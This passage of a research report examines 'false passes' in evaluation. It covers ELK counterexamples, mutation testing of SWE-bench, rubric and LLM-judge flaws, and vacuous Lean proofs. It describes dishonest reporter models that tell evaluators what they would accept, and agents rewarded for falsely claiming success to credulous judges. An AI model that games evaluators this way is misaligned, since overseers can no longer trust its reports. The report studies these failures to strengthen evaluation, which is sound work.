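In the training situations people are always right, so both reporters give the same answers and get the same score. If a swap is too subtle for people to notice, the translator reports that the diamond is gone, while the simulator reports that it is safe. The property is honesty, and the simulator is a false pass because it meets the criterion, agreement with people's answers, without being honest.

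In each round, the builder may argue that the breaker's case is implausible or contradicts itself. If the argument succeeds, the breaker has to find another case; otherwise, the builder has to find another proposal.

After the first proposal fails, the builder proposes better labels. A trusted person operates the vault while trying to fool an observer, then labels what really happened. Suppose a person could think of a hundred weaknesses in the camera's software, but the observer thinks of only three. If the operator uses a different one, the observer sees nothing wrong. A reporter that simulates the observer then gets the answer wrong, while the translator gets it right.

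The breaker responds with a reporter that simulates an ideally careful person, who checks all hundred weaknesses. This reporter misses the operator's tampering only if the predictor misses it too, in which case the translator is also wrong. But the reporter still misses an attack that relies on a fact about transistors that no person knows.

So the builder suggests using AI assistants to teach people more science, so that they can label attacks like that one. The breaker's reply relies on ARC's requirement that the method take little more compute than training the predictor alone. Training a network to predict how proteins fold may take much less compute than training one that can also explain why they fold that way. Within ARC's limit, people may therefore never catch up with the predictor, and a reporter that simulates the best-informed person they could produce will pass.

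The builder next tries to separate the two reporters by how they reach their answers. The predictor presumably computes what happens in the room before what the camera will show. The translator needs only the earlier results, while the simulator needs the predicted video, so the builder penalises reporters that rely on later results.

The breaker describes a robber who first tampers with the camera so that it always shows the diamond, and who will steal the diamond only if nobody can find out. After the tampering, the robber may or may not go through with the theft, but people will certainly believe the diamond is safe. A dishonest reporter can answer "safe" as soon as it finds either that the diamond is safe or that people will think so. This lets it answer earlier than an honest reporter, so the penalty favours it.

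Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results*, a report on a contest for new proposals, includes another round between a builder and a breaker. The builder proposes rewarding reporters whose answers vary more with the predictor's internal state, because an honest answer should depend on that state. The breaker describes a reporter that uses the state only as a source of random numbers, to choose among stories that a person would find consistent with the video.

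In most of these rounds the breaker follows the near-pass recipe, starting from the bad reporter that the new condition excludes.

### From a described case to a theorem

A run of wins for the breaker might only mean that the builders were unimaginative. But in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) prove that no training method that depends only on a system's behaviour is guaranteed to produce an honest system, even if all the feedback during training is correct. Developers can reward answers only on the basis of what they can observe, so training may instead produce a system that gives the answers its evaluators would accept.

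An example adapted from one of theirs shows how this can happen. Suppose developers train a system to report the weather, and check its answers about wind against a gauge that works throughout training. Reporting the wind and reporting what the gauge will show earn the same reward, so nothing in the training determines which one the system learns. If the gauge later jams at zero on a windy day, the two answers will differ.

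The theorem does not cover methods that look inside the system, such as the penalty on later results. It also does not establish how often training would produce the dishonest system.

*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) uses feedback differently. It trains a language model under many levels of oversight and tells the model which level applies, in the hope that it will later answer as an ideal evaluator would want. A breaker could describe a model that has learned how answers change as evaluators improve but, when told the evaluator is ideal, gives whatever answer a slightly better human evaluator would accept. If none of the evaluators used in training can detect a certain kind of tampering, their feedback will not distinguish this model from an honest one.

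### When a described case should count

One objection to this method is that the worst case may never arise. Christiano and colleagues acknowledge that real predictors will be much messier than the probability models in their examples, and that many people expect that, in practice, training on easy questions will produce honest answers to harder ones.

They reply that a method that works on human-level systems may fail soon afterwards, with little warning and little time to find another. They also think the worst case may be easier to study, because rejecting a proposal on paper takes much less time than running an experiment. They defend the tidy models on the grounds that a method meant to work for any predictor must also work for a simple one.

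This is a good reason to look for worst cases, but a proposal with a counterexample may still be useful. Christiano and colleagues say that a practical attempt would probably use many of the ideas they rejected.

Researchers can also accept counterexamples too easily. *My research methodology*, which describes the same approach, aims for methods where nobody can tell a plausible story ending in serious misalignment. But people can disagree about what is plausible, and a determined critic can invent a story against almost anything. It helps to make the critic add details until the story either contradicts itself or clearly could happen.

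Christiano and colleagues also limit which counterexamples the breaker may use. The system must understand the question, its answer must be plainly wrong, and it must have the information to answer correctly. A fake diamond on the pedestal qualifies, but a dispute over whether a slightly dirty lens counts as tampering would not.

A reasonable rule is that a described case counts against a proposal if it meets the criterion as written, clearly lacks the property, and could occur under the conditions in which the proposal is supposed to work. One such case refutes a guarantee. If the proposal is meant to work only most of the time, it matters how the bad case scores compared with the intended one.

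If the bad case scores higher than the intended one, strong selection will tend to find it. The encrypting device scores higher than science and art, and the arm scores 10 while watching the coin scores 5. Anyone defending those proposals would have to explain why the system would not find the higher-scoring option. If the two cases score the same, as the two reporters do when every label is correct, the criterion gives no reason to expect one over the other. The outcome then depends on which one training finds more easily, which experiments may help settle.

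People who label thousands of videos will make some mistakes, and a reporter that copies those mistakes matches the labels more often than an honest one. With realistic labels, the human simulator can therefore outscore the direct translator, which makes it a more serious objection than if the two only tied.

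## Testing a test suite with slightly wrong programs

A tester can write a bad case as a program and see whether it passes the test suite. This makes it harder to argue that the case would never arise, which a proposal's defender can always do when a counterexample is only described.

Mutation testing systematically checks a test suite by running it on mutants, which are slightly changed copies of a correct program. The tests kill a mutant if at least one of them fails on it; otherwise, the mutant survives. Software tools can make the changes using fixed rules called mutation operators, such as replacing "equals" with "does not equal".

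Someone has to judge whether the change in a surviving mutant made the program wrong. If it did, the mutant is a near miss and a false pass, so it points to something the tests don't check.

### A worked example

Suppose a routine finds the largest number in a list. It stores the first number, then goes through the whole list, replacing the stored number whenever it finds a larger one. The test suite has two tests, which check that the routine returns 3 for [3,1,2] and 5 for [1,5,2].

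| Change to the routine | Result for [3,1,2] | Result for [1,5,2] | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Look for smaller numbers instead of larger ones | 1 | 1 | Killed |
| Return the last number in the list | 2 | 2 | Killed |
| Start with 0 as the best so far | 3 | 5 | Survives |
| Leave out the last number | 3 | 5 | Survives |
| Also replace the best so far when a number equals it | 3 | 5 | Survives |
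| Start going through the list at the second number | 3 | 5 | Survives |

The mutant that starts with 0 is wrong for lists of negative numbers, and the one that leaves out the last number is wrong when the largest number comes last. The final two mutants behave exactly like the original program on every input, because replacing a number with an equal one changes nothing and the first number is already the best so far. Mutants like these are called equivalent mutants.

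The mutation score is the number of killed mutants divided by the number of non-equivalent mutants. Here it is 2/4, or 50%. Adding the list [−3,−2,−1], for which the routine should return −1, raises the score to 100%, because the two surviving mutants return 0 and −2. If the tester had also counted the equivalent mutants, the score could not have risen above 4/6, or 67%, whatever tests they added.

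Even a score of 100% doesn't show that the tests are complete. A routine that ignores everything after the thousandth number would pass all three.

### Two assumptions

The technique dates from the 1970s. Budd (1980), in *Mutation Analysis of Program Test Data*, credits the idea to his doctoral adviser, Richard Lipton. DeMillo, Lipton and Sayward (1978) presented it to working programmers in *Hints on Test Data Selection*. The technique relies on two assumptions.

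If a program's possible inputs are unlimited, passing a finite set of tests can't guarantee that it is correct, because it could store the right answers for the tested inputs and do anything on the rest. Budd, DeMillo and colleagues, in *Theoretical and Empirical Studies on Using Program Mutation*, therefore consider only programs written by a competent programmer who understands the task. They assume that if such a program is wrong, it is "close" to being right.

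The other assumption is the coupling effect. According to DeMillo, Lipton and Sayward, tests that uncover simple errors often also uncover much more complex ones. If so, a tester can use mutants with a single change instead of trying every combination of changes. In the example, [−3,−2,−1] also exposes a routine that both starts with 0 and leaves out the last number. But coupling can fail if two errors cancel out on the inputs the tester tries.

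### Why nobody can always recognise an equivalent mutant

For any program Q, we can write a program that runs Q silently and then prints 0. A mutant that prints 1 instead behaves differently only if Q finishes. If Q runs forever, neither program prints anything, so the two are equivalent. A method that always recognised equivalent mutants could therefore determine whether any given program finishes, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no method can do that. Computer scientists call such problems undecidable.

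Many individual cases are still easy, like the two in the table. Shu, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models for Multi-Lingual Equivalent Mutant Detection*, cite a range of 4% to 39% for the share of equivalent mutants. They compared detection methods on 4,390 pairs of programs and mutants in Java and C. Language models did better overall than older methods based on compilers or simpler machine learning. The best results came from models given extra training on labelled examples rather than only instructions.

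A mutant that behaves differently from the original program may still be correct. For example, if a list of customers sorted by age can show two 40-year-olds in either order, a mutant that swaps them is correct but not equivalent to the original, and a test that kills it is too strict.

### Adding tests to a benchmark

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming problems that AI developers have widely used to compare coding agents. Each problem comes from an open-source Python project. The agent receives the project's code and an issue, which reports a fault or requests a change, and writes a patch, or set of changes to the code. The patch must pass tests from the project that the agent cannot see, including those the project's developers added when they resolved the issue. The developers wanted to check their own solution, known as the reference patch or gold patch, and had no reason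 to write tests that would separate every correct patch from every wrong one.

*SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) used the language model GPT-5 to add tests in two stages. The first stage looks for relevant code that the tests never run. The model reads the issue, the reference patch and the developers' tests, and writes more tests. It then loosens any that depend on details of the reference patch, such as the exact wording of an error message. Next, an analysis called program slicing finds the lines in the same function or class that affect the patched lines or depend on them. If the tests miss any of these lines, the model writes tests that run them.

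A test can run a line of code without checking that its result is right, so the second stage uses mutants, which are wrong versions of a reference patch that still pass the developers' tests. The model writes up to two for each patch. In one problem, a program that reads data files had to accept the word "NO" in any mix of capital and small letters. The mutant accepted "NO" and "no" but not "No", which the developers had never tested.

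Three language models then vote on whether each mutant is relevant to the issue and whether it is equivalent to the reference patch. The vote is necessary because the model that writes the mutants makes mistakes. In one case it claimed to have introduced a fault when it had only left out a comment. If a mutant passes the tests but the majority judges it not equivalent, the model adds a test to catch it. If a mutant fails but the majority judges it equivalent, the model loosens the tests.

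Yu and colleagues collected 11,041 patches that had passed the original tests, from the 30 highest-ranked agents. Of these patches, 2,184 (19.8%) failed the new tests. The top agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, which put the agent in fifth place. The new leader scored 65.4%.

The next table shows how much each stage contributed.

| Tests in use | Problems with a newly rejected patch | Average fall in score |
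|---|---|---|
| The model's first tests only | 190 | 10.3 points |
| With tests for lines not yet run | 198 | 11.3 points |
| With tests based on mutants as well | 251 | 14.6 points |

Most of the fall came from asking a model for more tests. Mutants added about 3.3 points to the fall, but they exposed gaps in 53 problems where the earlier tests had found nothing.

Yu and colleagues also tried the method on 150 problems from SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark. On 97 of them, it rejected at least one patch that had passed the benchmark's tests. This suggests that a benchmark can be hard for agents and still have weak tests.

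### One password and one missing requirement

One of the 500 problems concerns Django, a framework for building websites. Django can start a separate program for working with a PostgreSQL database, and the task is to make it supply the password through an environment variable, a named setting that one program passes to another. Python accepts only text as the value of such a variable, so the reference patch first converts the password to text. Twenty-five of the agents' patches left out this conversion.

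Patches that did not convert the password to text passed the developers' test, because its password, "secret", is already text. They failed the new test, which used a whole number. A patch that is correct apart from this conversion is a near miss, and it shows that the original tests leave out the requirement that Django should also work when the password is not text.

It is less clear whether this should be a requirement. The issue is a request for the environment variable and does not mention other types of password. A user who entered 123456 without quotation marks would get an error instead of a database connection, though a defender of the 25 patches could say that users should write passwords as text. The near miss shows that the test leaves this case out, but someone still has to decide whether the test should cover it.

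The same problem had another gap. In *Probe to Generate*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2026) found a surviving variant that goes wrong if the environment variable already exists and also skips an error check. The developers' test could not detect either fault because it simulated a successful run in which the variable did not exist.

### How well the new tests were checked

A new test can reject correct patches. Yu and colleagues inspected the new tests for all 500 problems and found that 53 problems had tests requiring details specific to the reference patch. One issue, for example, required only that the testing tool pytest stop crashing when it displays a certain kind of data. The reference patch also limited the display to 42 characters, and the new tests required every other patch to do the same. Yu and colleagues corrected these tests by hand, and the results above include the corrections.

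Without those 53 problems, the new tests reject 1,683 patches instead of 2,184, and the average score falls by 11.2 points instead of 14.6. About a tenth of the problems therefore account for 23% of the rejections. The corrected tests reject at least one passing patch on 45 of the 53 problems (85%), compared with 206 of the other 447 (46%). The developers' tests for the 53 may have been unusually weak, or some of the corrected tests may still be too strict.

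Yu and colleagues report a false-negative rate of 10.6%, but this is the share of problems whose tests needed correcting, not the share of correct patches that the tests reject. They also examined 100 rejected patches to sort them by type of error, not to count how many were correct. Reviews by the projects' own maintainers would give a more direct estimate of how many passing patches are wrong.

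The vote on equivalence agreed with human judgement on 98 of 100 randomly chosen mutants. That is reassuring, but less so if few of the 100 were equivalent, because calling every mutant non-equivalent would then be almost as accurate.

### A second attempt on the same benchmark

Li and colleagues applied a method they call PROBE to the same 500 problems. They made mutants with 32 fixed operators, trying each one ten times where it fitted the code. They also asked GPT-5-mini for ten subtly wrong variants of each reference patch. After they filtered out apparent equivalents, at least one mutant survived the original tests in 385 problems, or 77%. In a sample of 77 of these problems, the most common reason for survival was that the tests tried too few kinds of input (56%).

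They kept a new test only if the reference patch passed it and at least one surviving mutant failed it. The reference patch also had to keep passing after they rewrote it without changing its behaviour, for instance by renaming variables. A language model then removed tests that seemed tied to the reference patch. The checks for such overfitting discarded 23% of the candidates and left 1,014 tests for 211 problems.

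Rewriting the patch exposes tests that depend on how the code is written, but not tests that require unnecessary behaviour. A rewritten patch that still limits the display to 42 characters would pass a test that requires that limit, so only the language model's screening could remove the test.

The new tests lowered the scores of ten leading agents by 4.2 to 9.0 points and rejected 329 of their patches. One of these patches changed the function Django uses to write special characters in web pages, but not the function that has to convert them back. The developers had tested only the first function, while the new test ran both together.

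Li and colleagues examined 66 of the rejected patches and concluded that all were wrong, although they elsewhere describe one as ambiguous. This is better evidence than Yu and colleagues give about their rejections, but the researchers were still judging their own tests.

The agent that originally scored 78.8% scores 72.4% with PROBE's tests, ten points more than with the SWE-ABS tests. Either PROBE missed many wrong patches or SWE-ABS rejected many correct ones, and both may be true. PROBE probably missed some. UTBoost, an earlier method that Li and colleagues ran for comparison, rejected 129 patches from the same ten agents, and only 14 of these were among the 329 that PROBE rejected. Unless many of the rejections are mistaken, this small overlap means there are probably more wrong patches that neither method found.

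### How the two assumptions hold up

Yu and colleagues sorted 100 rejected patches by cause, which offers some evidence on whether wrong programs are close to correct ones. They attributed 47 to faulty logic and 35 to incomplete fixes, but only one to an off-by-one number. This seems to count against the assumption that wrong programs are close to correct, although a fault in logic can be very small. In one example, a "Save as new" button should have appeared for anyone with permission to add records. The agent's patch also required permission to change records, and deleting that condition would have fixed it.

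Incomplete fixes can be further from correct. One patch for SymPy, an algebra program, changed one of the places where the code creates a certain kind of object but missed several others. Whether such a patch is close to correct depends on how we measure distance. These patches had passed the original tests, so they are probably closer to correct than most wrong programs. In any case, the assumption was about competent human programmers, and AI agents wrote these patches.

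Early experiments with particular classes of fault supported the coupling effect, but PROBE's results are less favourable. Mutants made by fixed operators survived in only 50 problems. In 335 others, the tests killed every operator mutant tried, but at least one of the language model's variants survived. A test suite can therefore catch every simple change tried and still miss less mechanical ones.

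The language model had seen the tests and was generating variants to pass them, so this is not a clean test of coupling. Over half of its surviving variants mainly changed a condition, so they were not necessarily more complex than the operator mutants. DeMillo and colleagues also claimed only that coupling holds in many cases.

There is better evidence that artificial faults help testers find real ones. Li and colleagues wrote their tests to kill mutants, without using any agent's patch, and the tests rejected 329 agent patches. Tests based on the language model's variants caught all but 12 of these.

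### Using mutants to grade test writers

*TestSuiteBench* (Egashira, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) gave AI agents detailed specifications of 165 command-line applications, without the code, and had them write a complete test suite for each. It then ran each suite on an average of 74 mutants per application, each designed to violate a single requirement. A reference suite catches every mutant, so none is equivalent to the correct program and a perfect score is possible. Of the mutants, 73% fail exactly one reference test.

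A test that fails every program would kill every mutant, so Egashira and colleagues excluded tests that the correct program fails. The validity rate is the share of an agent's tests that the correct program passes.

Claude Opus 5 did best, but its tests killed only 55.5% of the mutants, despite a validity rate of 96.1%. GPT-6 Astra's tests killed 50.1%, and the other four agents stayed below 40%. Lack of understanding does not explain these scores, since programs that the two leading agents wrote from the same specifications passed about 92% of the reference tests. Access to the correct program raised GPT-5.6 Sol's validity rate from 94.4% to 98.4%, but its mutation score only from 37.7% to 38.1%.

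Some of the missed mutants have obvious faults. One search tool should accept several files, but its mutant ignores the second. Sol's test missed this because it supplied only one file. Another mutant generates a script for the wrong command shell when a user requests one for Elvish. Opus's test missed this because it checked only that the script was long and mentioned certain commands.

The mutation score is also a proxy. These mutants cover only requirements that the reference suite already tests, so an agent's suite could score 100% and still have the same gaps as the reference suite. Mutants can also be too specialised. In a trial without the usual precautions, one mutant failed only when it received the exact three website names used in a reference test. An agent could test that requirement properly with other names and still miss the mutant. Egashira and colleagues therefore required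 mutants to change the program's general logic and removed any that depended on particular inputs.

### Tests that reject correct programs

Mutation testing mainly detects false passes, but test suites also produce false fails. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced software engineers reviewed each problem, and another team checked the flaws they reported. The audit found that at least 82 of the 138 problems (59.4%) had tests that reject correct solutions.

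In 49 of the 82 problems, the tests were too narrow, meaning they required particular implementation details. One issue asked for a diagram tool to read type hints, which are notes in the code about what kind of data it handles. The tests tried to import a function called `get_annotation`, a name the issue never mentions, so a patch that did the work under another name failed. In another 26 problems, the tests were too wide and checked things the description had not asked for. In one, the developers' patch had resolved three issues, but the problem described only one of them. Models often fixed that issue but failed the tests for the other two.

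OpenAI chose problems that a model kept failing, where overly strict tests are most likely to turn up, so 59.4% is not an estimate for the whole benchmark. But even if the other 362 problems were sound, 82 of the 500, or 16%, would still be flawed.

Such tests also reward a model for remembering the developers' solution. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required a parameter called `edit_only` that the issue did not explicitly ask for, and the model wrote in its reasoning that Django had added this parameter in a later version. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark and recommended SWE-bench Pro instead. OpenAI's later audit, *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, estimated that about 30% of SWE-bench Pro tasks are broken.

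Auditors can disagree about whether a new test repairs a suite or adds a flaw to it. The test with the numeric password may be too wide by OpenAI's standard, because the issue doesn't mention numeric passwords. Yu and colleagues examined only patches that had passed the original tests, so their new tests could lower a score but could not restore a correct patch that the original tests had rejected. The top agent's real success rate could therefore be above or below 62.2%.

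To find false fails, a tester needs correct programs that differ from the reference as much as the requirements allow. These are harder to make than mutants, because small changes to one solution rarely produce a substantially different one. A better way to get them is to have several people solve the problem independently, using only the description the agents receive. The tester can then run the tests on their solutions.

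## Testing rubrics, model judges and formal statements

Many tasks have no test suite, because no program can decide whether a report is well argued or a spreadsheet is easy to use. People often write a rubric instead, a list of conditions in ordinary language, and have a language model judge whether a piece of work meets each one. A false pass can then occur because the rubric leaves out a condition or because the judge applies one wrongly. In mathematics, a program can do the judging if someone states the problem in a formal language, but people still have to check that the formal statement matches the problem they meant.

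### Comparing attempts at one task

*RubricCraft* (Hasanbeig, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) looks for faults in a rubric by grading several attempts at the same task. In its invented example, someone asks for a Total column on the Q3 sheet of a sales workbook and wants the other sheets left unchanged. The rubric has three conditions.

| Attempt | There is a Total column | Each total equals the sum of its row | Other sheets are unchanged |
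|---|---|---|---|
| Writes a formula in each row | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Works out the sums and pastes them in as numbers | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Writes the formulas, but also restyles a header on another sheet | Pass | Pass | Depends on the judge |

The first two attempts get the same marks, but if someone later corrects a monthly figure, only the formulas will update the total. If the person wanted totals that update, the attempt with pasted numbers should not have passed, and the rubric needs a condition requiring them. The third attempt shows that another condition is vague, because the rubric doesn't specify whether restyling a header counts as a change. Both gaps are easy to miss when reading the rubric on its own.

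Hasanbeig and colleagues describe four kinds of defect, each with a sign that shows up across attempts:

- A condition is unfair if it fails work that does what the task asked. Many attempts will fail it, but someone has to look at the evidence to decide whether the attempts or the condition are at fault.
- A rubric is incomplete if attempts differ in a way that matters and no condition covers the difference.
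- A condition is non-discriminative if every attempt gets the same verdict on it.
- A condition is non-checkable if the evidence cannot settle it. Verdicts then tend to change when a judge grades the same work again or reads the condition in different words.

A condition that every attempt passes may still be worth keeping. All three attempts added a Total column, but if the rubric didn't require one, a workbook without it could pass.

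The procedure has four steps:

1. Collect attempts that differ in approach and quality, for example by using several models. If all the attempts are good, or all are bad, most conditions will give the same verdict every time.
2. Grade each attempt on every condition and record the evidence for each verdict.
3. Compare the attempts with one another and list the important differences that no condition covers.
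4. Add, reword or remove conditions, then grade the same attempts again. Any change in the scores will then come from the rubric and not from new work.

Hasanbeig and colleagues had AI models carry out all four steps. They tested the resulting rubrics on three leading models' outputs for 259 tasks from the benchmark SpreadsheetBench v2. They counted an output as wrong if fewer than 80% of the cells it should have changed matched the benchmark's reference workbook. Their rubrics passed 29.5% of the wrong outputs, compared with 42.6% for rubrics that a model wrote from only the task and the original workbook.

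Comparing attempts does not explain this improvement. Hasanbeig and colleagues built those rubrics using one attempt per task, and the model that drafted them had seen how the reference workbook differed from the original. They also graded GPT-6 Astra's outputs with three versions of the rubrics. The unrepaired drafts passed 32.7% of its wrong outputs, the version repaired using a single attempt passed 32.1%, and the version repaired using three models' attempts passed 40.6%. The simple rubrics passed 47.3%.

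Some of that rise may be an improvement. AI reviewers examined 19 repairs that the system made only when it had attempts from all three models. They judged that 11 improved the rubric, 4 made it worse and 4 made little difference. They also concluded that the reference workbook was wrong on 11 of the 19 tasks. A correct output that disagrees with a wrong reference counts as a false pass.

But some of the harmful repairs made the rubric accept a mistake that all three models had made. Comparing attempts cannot reveal a fault they all share, so someone can add an attempt with a deliberate fault, as software testers do with mutants. For the sales workbook, the fault could be a total that leaves out the last month.

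### Tasks that fail on a single item

Some benchmarks pass an answer only if it meets every item in a rubric. *Agentic Context Learning with Self-Discovered Specification* (Zhong, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies one of these, CL-Bench, whose 1,899 tasks require a model to learn unfamiliar rules from a long document. GPT-5.1 met 76% of the rubric items but passed only 22.6% of the tasks. It failed exactly one item in each of 281 tasks. Zhong and colleagues call these answers near misses, which in this report's terms are near passes. They also describe most failures as near misses, although the 281 are only about a fifth of the failed tasks.

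To check that the one unmet item was the obstacle, they removed it from each of the 281 rubrics and had the model answer again from scratch. They needed new answers because the old ones had already met every other item and would all have passed. After three runs, 99% of the tasks passed, which suggests that the model had not met the other items just by luck.

Zhong and colleagues do not state how they combined the three runs, which affects how strongly the results suggest this. If one pass in three was enough, tasks with a 79% chance of passing each run would also reach 99%, because 1 − 0.21³ ≈ 0.99.

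The check does not show whether the item belonged in the rubric, because the failed answer would pass without the item whether the item was essential or unfair. In one example, the document says the model must write the exact flag `Sequence_Gap_Warning` if an event log skips a reserved number, and an answer that notices the gap but writes "missing_id" fails. The answer deserves to fail if another program searches the log for that flag, but the item would be unfair if the document had never mentioned the flag.

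To tell the two apart, someone has to check whether the task or the document supports the item. Zhong and colleagues checked about 17,500 items on local rules, such as formats and required wording, and found support for 95.5% of them. Only 70 had no basis in the text, and the rest were too short to judge. About 212 of the 281 single failures involved items of this general kind. Models are especially likely to fail an item that nothing in the text supports, so the 70 could account for as many as a third of those 212 failures. The 95.5% figure is reassuring about the benchmark as a whole, but it doesn't show whether the items behind these failures were fair.

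A failed answer can also help test whether the rest of the rubric is complete. Suppose someone adds the correct flag to every line of the log that contains "missing_id", including lines with no gap. If the log now passes, the rubric needs an item about false warnings.

### Paired answers for a model judge

Even with a sound rubric, a judge may overlook a fault. One can test for this by pairing a good answer with a near miss and checking whether the judge passes only the good one. *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* (2020) developed this idea for testing language models. A contrast set is a sample of cases close to an original case, each with its own correct label. A model is consistent on the set only if it gets every case right.

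Consistency, which requires grading both answers in a pair correctly, is harder to achieve than accuracy. Suppose a judge grades 100 pairs, each with one good answer and one bad one. If it passes everything, it grades half the answers correctly but no pair correctly. If it passes all the good answers and 40% of the bad ones, it grades 80% of the answers correctly but only 60% of the pairs.

The two answers should have the same length, tone and layout, or the judge may react to a difference in one of those instead. It also helps to include pairs that differ only in something irrelevant, such as the font, and so should get the same verdict. According to *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026), earlier research found that judges can ignore relevant edits as well as irrelevant ones.

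That paper scores judges on the reasons they give, because a judge can easily flag a problem for the wrong reason. A judge that rejects a faulty budget because of its headings reaches the right verdict, but it may well pass a budget with the same fault and better headings.

A judge also needs the evidence that would reveal an error. The spreadsheets that Hasanbeig and colleagues collected contained formulas without their calculated results. In one, a model had counted a bond's entire $15,900 final payment as interest, which turned a gain of $825 into $15,825. The judge read the formulas as correct and gave full marks. With the same rubric and a copy in which Excel had calculated the results, it identified the error and gave 2.7 out of 4. Across the tasks, recalculating the workbooks removed about a third of the false passes from the RubricCraft rubrics. Paired answers used to test a judge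 should therefore be in exactly the form that it will receive in use.

### Which way judges err

In *OSReward* (2026), model judges decided whether AI agents had completed tasks on a computer. Most judges recognised successful runs but accepted many failed ones. Wrong acceptances outnumbered wrong rejections by three to one overall, and by about two to one among the strongest judges. These ratios depend partly on how many runs had failed, but most judges were also less accurate on failed runs than on successful ones. A smaller group, including GPT-5.2, was strict instead.

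The judges relied much more on the agent's own account than on the screenshots, so they were most likely to miss a failure when the agent finished by claiming success. An evaluator can test any judge for this by having it grade a failed run that ends with "I saved the file", then grade the same run with that sentence deleted. The file is missing in both versions, so if the verdict changes, the judge was relying on the claim. Training an agent against such a judge would reward it for claiming success.

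Giving the judge a correct answer to compare with may change the direction of its errors. In *Beyond Case Law* (2026), a judge with official answers to questions about Korean statutes agreed with human graders 88.3% of the time, and its false-negative rate was 10.8%. It tended to fail answers that were more detailed than a short official answer. But it also frequently passed generic answers that lacked a required name, such as the Ministry of National Defense.

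The two projects used different tasks, so they do not show how much difference the official answers made. To measure that, someone would have to give the same judge the same work with and without the official answers.

Using several judges helps only if they make different mistakes. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared decision models, a cheaper kind of judge, with three language models. In one comparison, the language models' median verdict never beat the most accurate single judge and trailed it by up to 12.8 percentage points. This comparison favored the single judge, because the researchers used the same answers to pick it. But on 84 answers where a decision model was confidently wrong, the language models' median verdict matched its wrong verdict 73 times. Paired answers can reveal errors that all the judges share, because whoever made the decisive change determines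 the correct verdict without relying on a vote.

### Statements that are true for no good reason

Lean is a programming language in which mathematicians can write a statement and its proof, and a program then checks every step. The checker can have faults, as Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) showed with a bogus proof that some versions of Lean accepted. Even a perfect checker establishes only that the proof supports the statement as written.

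One danger is vacuous truth. A statement of the form "everything with property A has property B" is false only if something has A and lacks B, so if nothing has A, the statement is true whatever B is. For example, the statement "every infinite sequence of positive whole numbers in which each number is smaller than the last contains a 7" is true because no such sequence exists. A decreasing sequence of positive whole numbers that starts at 10, for instance, has at most ten terms. For the same reason, it is also true that no such infinite sequence contains a 7.

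The same thing can happen by accident. Suppose engineers want to prove that a controller answers every request within one second, but they define "request" so narrowly that nothing qualifies. The checker will accept a proof even if the controller never answers anyone.

*Silent Success* (Jeon, 2026) describes a definition by Beer and colleagues that covers such cases. In a given system, a part of a formula affects the formula if replacing that part can change whether the formula is true. A formula is vacuous if at least one of its parts does not affect it. The engineers could therefore replace "within one second" with "never" and see whether the statement still holds. A simpler check is to find at least one request that fits the definition.

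### Proving an easier problem

A statement can also have real content but be weaker than the one people care about. The Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős posed many problems that are still unsolved, and his wording was sometimes ambiguous. Thomas Bloom, who collects the problems on a website, worked out the most sensible version of each, according to Quanta Magazine (2026).

In November 2025, Aristotle, a theorem-proving system from the company Harmonic, proved a Lean version of Erdős problem 124. Mathematicians discussed the result in *Erdos 124 AI Solution* (Nguyễn, 2025), a thread on the Lean community's forum. One of them, Kevin Buzzard, wanted someone who knew the problem to confirm that the formal statement was right before anyone got excited.

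Bloom replied that the proof was correct and that Erdős had asked this question in two problem collections from 1997. But Erdős and three co-authors had asked a harder version in a 1996 paper, and the new proof did not appear to help with that one. Bloom thought Erdős might have meant the harder version in 1997 too and misstated it, though he called this pure speculation.

Whether Aristotle's result is a false pass therefore depends on what people wanted, which Lean cannot check. The result is a correct pass if they wanted a solution to a problem that Erdős published, but a false pass if they wanted an answer to the question from 1996.

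The proof was short and easy. For a problem that had been open for decades, that is a good reason to reread the statement, but it doesn't show that the statement is wrong. Bloom pointed out that a problem can stay open for 30 years because nobody has seriously tried to solve it.

The risk is greater if the same system writes the formal statement and proves it. *From 67% to 97%* (igorrivin, 2026) reports a test of Aristotle on 823 problems from a classic analysis textbook. Lean accepted a proof for 97.6% of them, but only 67.3% of the formal statements matched the problem in the book. At least 31% of the accepted proofs were therefore false passes, since (97.6 − 67.3)/97.6 is 0.31. The post is self-published and promotes its authors' own system, so the figures need independent confirmation.

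Epoch AI, a research organisation, states open conjectures in Lean before it gives them to a model, which then has to prove either the conjecture or its negation. The model cannot make the problem easier by rewriting it, but the people who write the statement still can by mistake. Before using a statement, they can do several things to check it:

- Find an example that meets all the assumptions.
- Work out what the statement implies for small cases with known answers.
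- Have a prover try both the statement and its negation, and reread the statement if either turns out to be easy.
- Once there is a proof, remove the assumptions one at a time and see whether it still works. If it does, the assumption may be unnecessary, or someone may have written it wrongly.
- Think of an object that the statement should exclude, such as the empty list in the sorting example, and check that it does.

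### Passing by doing nothing

Jeon describes a similar problem in a release gate, a program that runs checks to determine whether a new version of some sensor-monitoring software can be released. On one run, the gate reported a pass after 48 seconds, although it had completed neither of the two false-alarm checks and only six of the eight consistency checks. One of the databases was not ready, so the missing checks had produced errors instead of results.

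The rule for false alarms counted failures only among the checks that had produced a result, and passed the software if there were none. When no check produced a result, this condition was vacuously true because there were no results to count. The gate kept passing the software for about two weeks. It also finished unusually quickly, which people are more likely to take as a good sign than a bad one.

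Jeon's repair compares the number of checks that ran with the number that should have run. It also adds a third verdict, "unable to determine", which blocks the release. The next run failed, and the gate passed again only after the missing checks were working. Jeon wrote 11 tests for the new rule, and 6 of them failed under the old rule. The repair covers only whether the checks ran, so a detector that ran but missed what it was meant to detect would still not have blocked a release.

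Jeon then found the same fault in one of his own tools, which searches files for identifying details. It had skipped the only file it received and reported a pass. He had read the code several times without noticing the fault, and found it only by running the tool. Jeon anonymised the monitoring system, so outsiders cannot inspect it, and he did not record how many other systems he examined and found sound. His cases show how a check can pass without examining anything, but not how often this happens.

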